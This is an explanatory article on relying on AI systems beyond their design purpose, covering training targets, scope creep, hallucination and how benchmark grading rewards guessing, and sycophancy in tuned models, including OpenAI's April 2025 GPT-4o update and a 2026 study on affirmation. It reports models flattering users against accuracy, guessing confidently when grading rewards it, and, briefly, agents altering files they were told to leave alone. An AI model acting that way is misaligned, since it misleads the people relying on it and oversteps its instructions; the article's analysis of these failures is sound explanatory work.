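# Using AI systems beyond their design purpose

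## What does it mean to use an AI system beyond its design purpose?

Using an AI system beyond its design purpose means relying on it for a task other than the one its developer offers it for. Developers train a system by choosing a quantity that a computer can measure and adjusting the system until it scores well. They then sell it for some purpose, and people come to depend on it for things it was neither trained nor sold to do. This is common and often useful, but it also produces some characteristic errors.

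In an invented example, a company trains a dictation tool to turn speech into text and sells it to offices for letters and memos. The tool contains a speech recogniser and a language model, licensed from another firm, that tidies the punctuation. A hospital buys the tool, and its doctors start dictating clinical notes. Some months later, a doctor notices that the language model can shorten notes on request, and the hospital adds a button for summaries. Later, someone asks the model what illness a summary suggests and gets a plausible list of diagnoses, so the hospital adds a button for that too.

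Four things in this story can come apart:

- The *optimisation target* is the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise. For the speech recogniser, it is the probability of the words that a human transcriber typed for the same recording.
- The *stated purpose* is what the developer or seller says the system is for (laws speak of "intended purpose" or "intended use"). Here it is office dictation.
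- The *task* is what the deploying organisation sets: notes, then summaries, then diagnoses.
- The *reliance* is what a particular user depends on the output for, which nobody may ever have written down.

A dictation tool's training target already differs from its stated purpose on the day the company ships it. An office wants letters that say what the speaker meant, while training counts wrong or missing words. A tool that scores well on that count usually produces good letters, but the count treats a missing "not" much like a missing "the", even though leaving out "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

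The gap between the stated purpose and the hospital's task is what people normally mean by *off-purpose use*. It starts with the first clinical note, where it is arguably small because the tool is still turning speech into text and only the vocabulary has changed. The gap is very large with the diagnosis button.

The last gap is between the task the hospital gave the tool and how much the doctor relies on it. Hospital policy describes the summary as a draft that the doctor should check against the full note. But a doctor with nine minutes per patient reads only the summary. That doctor relies on the tool more than the hospital intended, even though neither the software nor the policy has changed.

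Someone who says "that's not what it's for" could mean that the system wasn't trained for that use or that the seller didn't promise it would work for it, and these two claims need different evidence. Even a buyer who uses the system only for its stated purpose is affected by any difference between that purpose and what the system was trained to do.

### How a language model gets its targets

Language models show best what an optimisation target is, because their developers change it several times along the way. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, start from the standard way of writing the probability of a whole text as a product:

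p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, and the upright bar means "given". Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) so that this product rises for text that people wrote. The training software gives each token a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and pretraining aims only to make the sum of these penalties small. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 1%, the penalty is 4.6. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produce a "base model".

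A base model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer, because questions usually follow one another in exam papers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They used human feedback to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, and later practice still follows the outline of their method.

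The team hired 40 contractors to write model answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about another 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it produced outputs, the reward model scored each one, and the language model shifted towards outputs that scored well.

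So one network was trained on three targets in succession: the probability of web text, the probability of the contractors' answers, and the reward model's score. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. It stands in for the raters' preferences, which themselves stand in for the quality of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

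Changing the target had large effects. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But after tuning on ratings, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing the old text-prediction target back into the last stage of training. A model can therefore have two targets at once, and improving it on one may make it worse on the other.

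Developers have since added automatic marking. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. They also distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Developers train models towards targets, but a product's stated purpose applies to the system built around those models. In the hospital example, the firm that trained the language model may never have heard of the dictation tool.

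### Off-purpose use can succeed

A system can be good at things nobody trained it to do, and the history of language models is strong evidence of this. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to predict text, using roughly 8 million web documents, and found that it had begun to translate, summarise and answer questions. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answers. That equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, although GPT-2 had used none of the test's more than 127,000 training examples.

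The paper's explanation is that the web contains many examples of people performing tasks in passing. A news story might quote a politician in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English. A model that can translate will predict those English words better than one that can't, so training a model to predict text also pushes it, in places, to learn translation. The paper also makes this argument more formally. When a translation exercise is written as a line of text, the training objective for translation is the ordinary text-prediction objective, scored only on the answer. A model that reached the best possible score on all text would therefore also reach the best possible score on the exercise. The paper concedes that real training may not get near that point, and in preliminary experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from explicit examples.

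Programming is a similar case. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a short description, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. To measure this ability, they wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, each with tests that a correct program must pass. GPT-3 solved 0% of them. A model of the same family solved 28.8% at the first attempt after further training on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, and 37.7% after additional training on correct, self-contained functions.

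The two findings are compatible, and both are relevant to the hospital. An ability that nobody aimed for can be real but still far too weak to depend on. Code generation became a usable product because developers noticed the ability, built a test for it and made it a target. They now train for it directly.

According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), early definitions of AI assumed that a system would perform the tasks it was designed and trained for, but by 2023 some definitions of general-purpose AI expressly covered tasks a system was not trained for. A *general-purpose model* is one that a developer offers for many tasks with no single stated use, so it has no narrow purpose to depart from. If a hospital uses such a model to summarise notes, there is little use in asking whether this is off-purpose, but it is still useful to ask whether the model summarises them well enough.

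### Misuse, over-reliance and malicious use

Since off-purpose use may go well, there has to be a separate word for the cases in which the system is wrong for the job. The usual word is *misuse*, and it comes from research on autopilots and control rooms. In a 1997 paper Parasuraman and Riley separated four ways in which people deal with automation:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Use | Operators voluntarily switch the automation on or off |
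| Misuse | Operators over-rely on it, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions |
| Disuse | Operators neglect or underuse it |
| Abuse | Designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for how people will then perform |

Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose the hospital's tool flags a dangerous illness that one patient in 1,000 has, catches every case, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 patients, and 50 of them will be false. Doctors will soon ignore the alarms, including the real one. The category of abuse extends beyond the operator to the people who bought and configured the machine, and abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. A hospital that installs a diagnosis button and shortens appointments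 because of it is partly responsible for whatever its doctors then fail to check.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) restated misuse in a way that fits AI tools better, as the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. In one of its examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

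That wording covers two mistakes. *Misuse* means relying on a system for a task it is unsuited to, without intending harm. A hospital that takes diagnoses from an unsuitable tool misuses it, even if every diagnosis happens to be right. *Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A doctor who dictates a letter and signs it without noticing that "hypotension" has become "hypertension" over-relies on the tool, even though the doctor is using it as the seller intended.

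Lee and See also help explain how a user moves from one task to another. They call trust *functionally specific* when it matches what each part of a system can do, and *overtrust* when it exceeds the system's capabilities. A doctor who has seen the tool spell drug names correctly for a year has good grounds for trusting its transcription and hardly any for trusting its diagnoses, but both appear on the same screen in the same typeface. Lee and See also say that operators who know what the designers intended automation to do will tend to trust it to do that. A stated purpose is therefore useful information even for someone who thinks it has no authority.

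None of this involves bad intent, unlike *malicious use*, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate risk category that includes scams, fraud and blackmail. The terms aren't always kept apart, since Bengio and colleagues also write of criminals "misusing" AI. But whether a user means harm is independent of whether the system suits the task. A fraudster who has a language model write a persuasive email is using it for something it does very well, and the task may look like ordinary office work from the outside.

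Some definitions are broader still. IBM's *Improper usage risk for AI* (2024), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, applies "improper usage" to any use of a model for a purpose its makers did not design it for. Taken literally, that definition would have made GPT-3's first programs improper. IBM's reason is narrower and more convincing. People who reuse a model without understanding its original data, design intent and goals may get behaviour they did not expect. This is an objection only to uninformed reuse, which a hospital could avoid by finding out how the tool performs.

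### Scope creep

The hospital ended up with a diagnostic system through a series of small additions, without ever deciding to buy one. This is called *scope creep*, or function creep, in which people gradually use a deployed tool for more purposes without assessing it afresh. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

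Under this definition, the change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, imperceptible because each step looks like more of the same, and contestable because people could reasonably have objected if asked. In *TILT seminar*, the abstract of a talk on the paper, Koops uses contestability to distinguish creep from innovation. With creep, people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change calls for discussion. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes the idea more simply as gradual expansion beyond the original mandate without an explicit decision.

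The steps in the hospital look alike because each one takes in text and produces text, but they differ in how someone could catch an error. A doctor can check a transcript against what she said and a summary against the full note. She can check a diagnosis only by going back to the patient, and perhaps waiting.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate rather than an exception. He says developers build these systems to be repurposed, as when a firm turns a system for controlling entry to its grounds into one that tracks attendance. In his view, calling creep an anomaly suggests that designers had more control than they ever did, and hides the question of who decided what the systems were for.

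He seems right about how common repurposing is, and his case is stronger for language models, which accept any request a user can type, than it was for databases. But the distinction can still matter. Koops objects to changes that nobody acknowledges or discusses, and that objection holds however common the changes are. If anything, frequent repurposing makes it more important to notice when a use has changed in kind.

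In all of these accounts, people widen the system's use. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, may also exceed its instructions, for instance by altering files that its user told it to leave alone. That is a failure to control the system's behaviour, whereas the hospital's tool did what its users asked at every step.

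## What happens when a text predictor is trusted for facts?

A doctor who uses the hospital's language model to shorten notes may also ask it for the usual dose of a common drug, or the year a rare syndrome was first described, and rely on the answer as she would on a reference book. But the first stage of the model's training only adjusted it to predict text. When people use such a model as a reference work, some of its answers are fluent, specific and false. Researchers usually call these errors *hallucinations*.

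### Why the errors look like facts

Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person predicts the date. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, so the model lowers its pretraining loss by giving nearly all the probability to 14 March.

The model can't learn a person's birthday if the date appears nowhere in its training text, but it has learned from countless other sentences that a date follows "was born on". Its average penalty is lowest, at about 5.9 per sentence, when it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Moving half of the total probability to a phrase such as "a date I don't know" would raise the penalty to about 6.6, because people who write "was born on" almost always give a date next.

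When a user asks for the birthday, the software chooses tokens according to these probabilities and produces a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The spelling, grammar and format will be correct, because those patterns recur so often that the model has learned them almost perfectly. Unlike an encyclopedia, which has no entry for a fact it lacks, a text predictor fills the gap with the kind of text that usually appears there, and the reader can't tell that date from one that a thousand documents support.

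In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

### Predicting failures from the training problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to predict where language models would fail by considering what developers train them to do, which is to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregression). They borrowed this method from cognitive science and biology. The human body plan, for instance, evolved from one suited to walking on four legs, which is partly why walking upright gives people back pain. The researchers expected language models to show similar traces of their training, because developers train them on one problem and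 users apply them to another.

"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model would do better on a common task than on an equally complex rare one, better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input was likely. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In many of these, a fixed rule determines the answer, so likelihood should make no difference.

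One task was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Other results for GPT-4 followed the same pattern:

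| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the likely or common case | Accuracy in the unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

These percentages don't estimate how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked tasks that push a model towards unlikely text. They also left the later tuning stages out of their analysis. But the form of the error does carry over to factual questions. The sentence about the apocalypse is good English, and a reader without the cipher text would have no reason to doubt it. If a true answer is unlikely as text, as an obscure or surprising fact often is, a model may produce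 a more familiar falsehood instead.

A year later, the same team repeated part of the work on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. That gap is no smaller in percentage points than GPT-4's.

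The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. On acronyms formed from the second letter of each word, o1 scored 99.9%, compared with 100% on the usual first-letter version, though the second-letter version took far more tokens. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter.

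These results come from a September 2024 preview model, so they can't show how large the effect is in 2026, but they do show that it persisted through one major change of training target. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could use ordinary program code for such tasks, since code doesn't judge probabilities. That would work for ciphers but not for facts that a program can't calculate, such as a stranger's birthday.

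### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues analyzed facts like these mathematically. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which a model has to sort texts into valid and invalid. Half of the test texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

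Their result, in its simplest form, is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the rate at which it fails the "is it valid?" test. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and the share of real text those texts make up.

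The unknown birthday, with one valid statement and 364 errors, shows how the formula works. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it counts all 365 statements as invalid. That is correct for every error but wrong for the one valid statement, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is ½. No text passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

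A model could escape the bound by being badly calibrated, as one that always answers "I don't know" does. But pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its penalty. The argument applies to any system that developers fit closely to the distribution of real text, whether or not it produces one word at a time. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that the autocomplete view of hallucination is misleading.

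For facts with no pattern behind them, the paper derives a more practical estimate. After pretraining, the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since those appear over and over. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If a large share of facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

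Invented references, which have reached court filings, fit this estimate less well. Authors and publishers repeat a publication's title in many places, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues describe a second category of error, in which the model represents something badly even though the information was available. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. A later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the answer right. In a 2026 version of the work, the team suggests that poor representation could also explain the false references, but this is a conjecture, and it makes the theory less useful for predicting which facts are safe to trust.

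*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Its first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then constructs a set of "true" answers that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, the second model's on the second, and so on. Every model is then wrong somewhere. The proof is valid, but it establishes very little about reference works because it doesn't show how often a model errs on questions that people ask. It also counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the more reasonable position that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

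### Why grading rewards guessing

Language models can abstain but rarely do, partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies out of ten, and its instructions could lead that model to rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

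Developers use these benchmark scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so the scores become something close to another optimisation target, even if nobody trains on them directly.

The remedy that the paper proposes is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the probability that an answer is right is p, the expected score from giving it is

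p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. For an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the best choice depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
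| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows how much grading can matter by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but when GPT-5-mini answered, it was right about 43% of the time, roughly twice as often as o4-mini.

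The researchers then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable mainly because it abstained more often.

This is good evidence that ordinary grading can favour the worse reference work. It doesn't prove that grading is the main reason hallucinations persist, because the team did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading schemes. Two of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people interpret such scores. However, the argument about expected scores holds regardless of who makes it.

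### Is the output indifferent to truth?

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that the word "hallucination" is too kind and misdescribes a model's false statements, because the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. They called their paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, using Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites their argument.

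This argument is largely correct as a description of pretraining. A common false sentence gets a smaller penalty than a rare true one. The argument also applies to the model's correct answers, since the same process produces them. On this view, a doctor who gets the right dose from the model has been lucky in a way that a reader of a checked reference book has not.

The later stages of training do have targets that depend at least partly on truth. Under automatic marking, a wrong answer in mathematics gets no credit, however plausible it sounds. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human ratings has reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, a rater's approval is a different target from truth and introduces its own errors.

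Search tools also help by putting the relevant document in the model's input, so that a fact which was rare in the training text appears a few lines above the answer. But if the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still favours a guess. Müller and colleagues add that showing sources may increase a system's apparent reliability more than its real reliability, since displaying a citation is easier than verifying it.

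A system can be indifferent to truth and still provide information about it. People rely on a thermometer because its reading changes with the temperature, and something similar holds for language models. Before its later training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Its training target did not include truth, yet the resulting probabilities carried a good deal of information about which answers were true.

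Hicks and his co-authors are right about the first stage of training, but their conclusion doesn't settle how far anyone should rely on a finished product. That depends on how closely its answers follow the facts, which researchers can measure.

### How often recent models are wrong

The *Nature* study also tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. Subtracting the published scores from one another gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong. The team then tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

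| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that their results are not a controlled comparison between models. SimpleQA's questions are also difficult, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president. Still, an error rate of 28% to 47% is far too high for a reference work on obscure facts.

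The safeguard supports the reply to Hicks and his co-authors, because it cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds without giving the models any new information. The models' inconsistency revealed many of the errors, though it can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. The safeguard also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

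Figures for ordinary use are much lower. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the company's own report on the model's tests, put false claims at 0.8% on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, according to Aigazine. It also reported at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The second figure can be higher because a response contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being false, about 8% of ten-claim responses would contain a false one. The grader was an AI model with web access, so it may have missed some errors.

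The gap between 0.8% and 47% is roughly what the theory predicts. Most everyday questions are about things that many people have written about, while SimpleQA's questions are about more obscure facts. A doctor is therefore much more likely to get a correct answer about a common drug than about a rare syndrome, but the two answers will look equally confident.

Published "hallucination rates" can also mislead because they use different denominators. The blog Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the 86% does not mean that GPT-5.5 was wrong on 86% of all questions. GPT-5 got 44% of all SimpleQA questions wrong, but by this measure its rate would also be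 about 86%.

The wide spread between these models suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model abstains. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, according to its system card, as cited in the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It did less well when the question contained a mistake, failing to reject the false premise in one case out of five. Newer models have followed all of these, so the exact numbers will already be out of date.

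A model that declines more than half of the questions would frustrate someone doing a quiz, but it might suit a hospital well. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false figure for a lift's weight limit. No single threshold for answering suits both cases, and a general-purpose model has to serve users in both.

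In principle, the hospital could state its own threshold in the instructions it gives the model. The *Nature* study also tested this, telling the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. The models abstained more often, but without the safeguard, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering.

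## What happens when a system tuned for approval is trusted for advice?

Suppose the doctor finds an error in a colleague's notes and points it out in an email to the whole department. That evening she asks the hospital's language model whether she was right to send it. The answer can't be looked up in a document or checked by a computer. In training, replies to questions like hers mostly had to please the people who rated them.

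*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Inventing a birthday is a different problem, because the model lacks the correct date. A sycophantic model may give sound advice about the email when a stranger describes the dispute, but worse advice when the sender asks.

### How approval turns into agreement

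Developers who train a language model on a reward model's score, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, can push it towards agreement without anyone asking for it. If raters slightly prefer agreeable replies, the reward model predicts their choices better by giving agreement some weight, and training then rewards the language model for agreeing.

Take two invented replies to the doctor. The candid one tells her that she was right about the error, but that copying in the department embarrassed her colleague and she should apologise for that. The flattering one praises her for putting patients first and suggests keeping a copy of the email in case he complains. Suppose the reward model's score works out as

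score = usefulness + w × agreement

with both qualities marked out of ten. The candid reply gets 8 for usefulness and 1 for agreement, and the flattering reply gets 7 and 9.

| Weight on agreement (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | Candid |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 8.8 | Flattering |

The flattering reply starts to win when agreement has a weight of 0.125, one eighth the weight of usefulness, because the two replies are close in usefulness but far apart in agreement. A real reward model is a neural network with no separate entry for agreement, so its developers can't read the weight directly.

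Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In reward models, a gap of d between two replies' scores commonly corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply. If raters pick the more agreeable of two equally useful replies 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2. But the last stage of training favors high scores rather than matching the raters' 55%, so the system can learn to give the more agreeable reply much more often than that.

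Developers usually limit this tuning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty and d is how much higher the agreeable reply's reward is than the alternative's, tuning to the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(d/β). With d at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that flattered in half of such cases before tuning would do so in 88% afterward.

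DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human preferences gives truth no influence on the reward. That goes too far, since later training rewards some correct answers. But his argument is much stronger for personal advice, because a rater who reads the doctor's question knows only her side of the story and will never learn how the colleague took the email.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

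OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case in which the balance between a model's training rewards shifted. It explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

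According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new thumbs signal probably added to the shift. The table shows this effect when w rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the weights or compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

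OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem because none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the new training signal had pushed up. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as wrong. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

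An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits the difference between writing help and advice. Someone who asks for a better paragraph can see at once whether it is better, so a thumbs-up is useful feedback. The doctor would have to rate the advice about her email before she knew how her colleague would react. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

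### How often models take the user's side

Withdrawing one update did not end sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 26 March 2026) reports tests of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study measured how often replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do, while earlier studies had mostly measured agreement with the user's explicit claims. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters them even though it contradicts what they said.

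The team used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Human replies to the requests for advice approved of the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases, although the forum had judged them all to be in the wrong. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful acts.

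The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Stanford (2026) applies this figure to the general requests and the Reddit posts in its news report on the study. The figure most likely means percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and no percentage increase from zero could give the models' 51%. On that reading, the models approved in about 87% of the general cases, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give only about 58%.

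The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The human rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add, in a preprint with the same title, that the models had to answer with one of two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. The general requests make a fairer comparison, but for those the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which left 885 of the 3,027 for the median model. They found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

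### How agreement affects the person asking

The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in which the community had blamed the person asking. They read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

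Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got approval and people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
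| Imagined dispute, with a human or AI named as the source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but they were still clear. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75% of people in the disapproval group apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% in the approval group. Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source significantly affected people's judgement of the dispute, although people trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it. Labelling a reply as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

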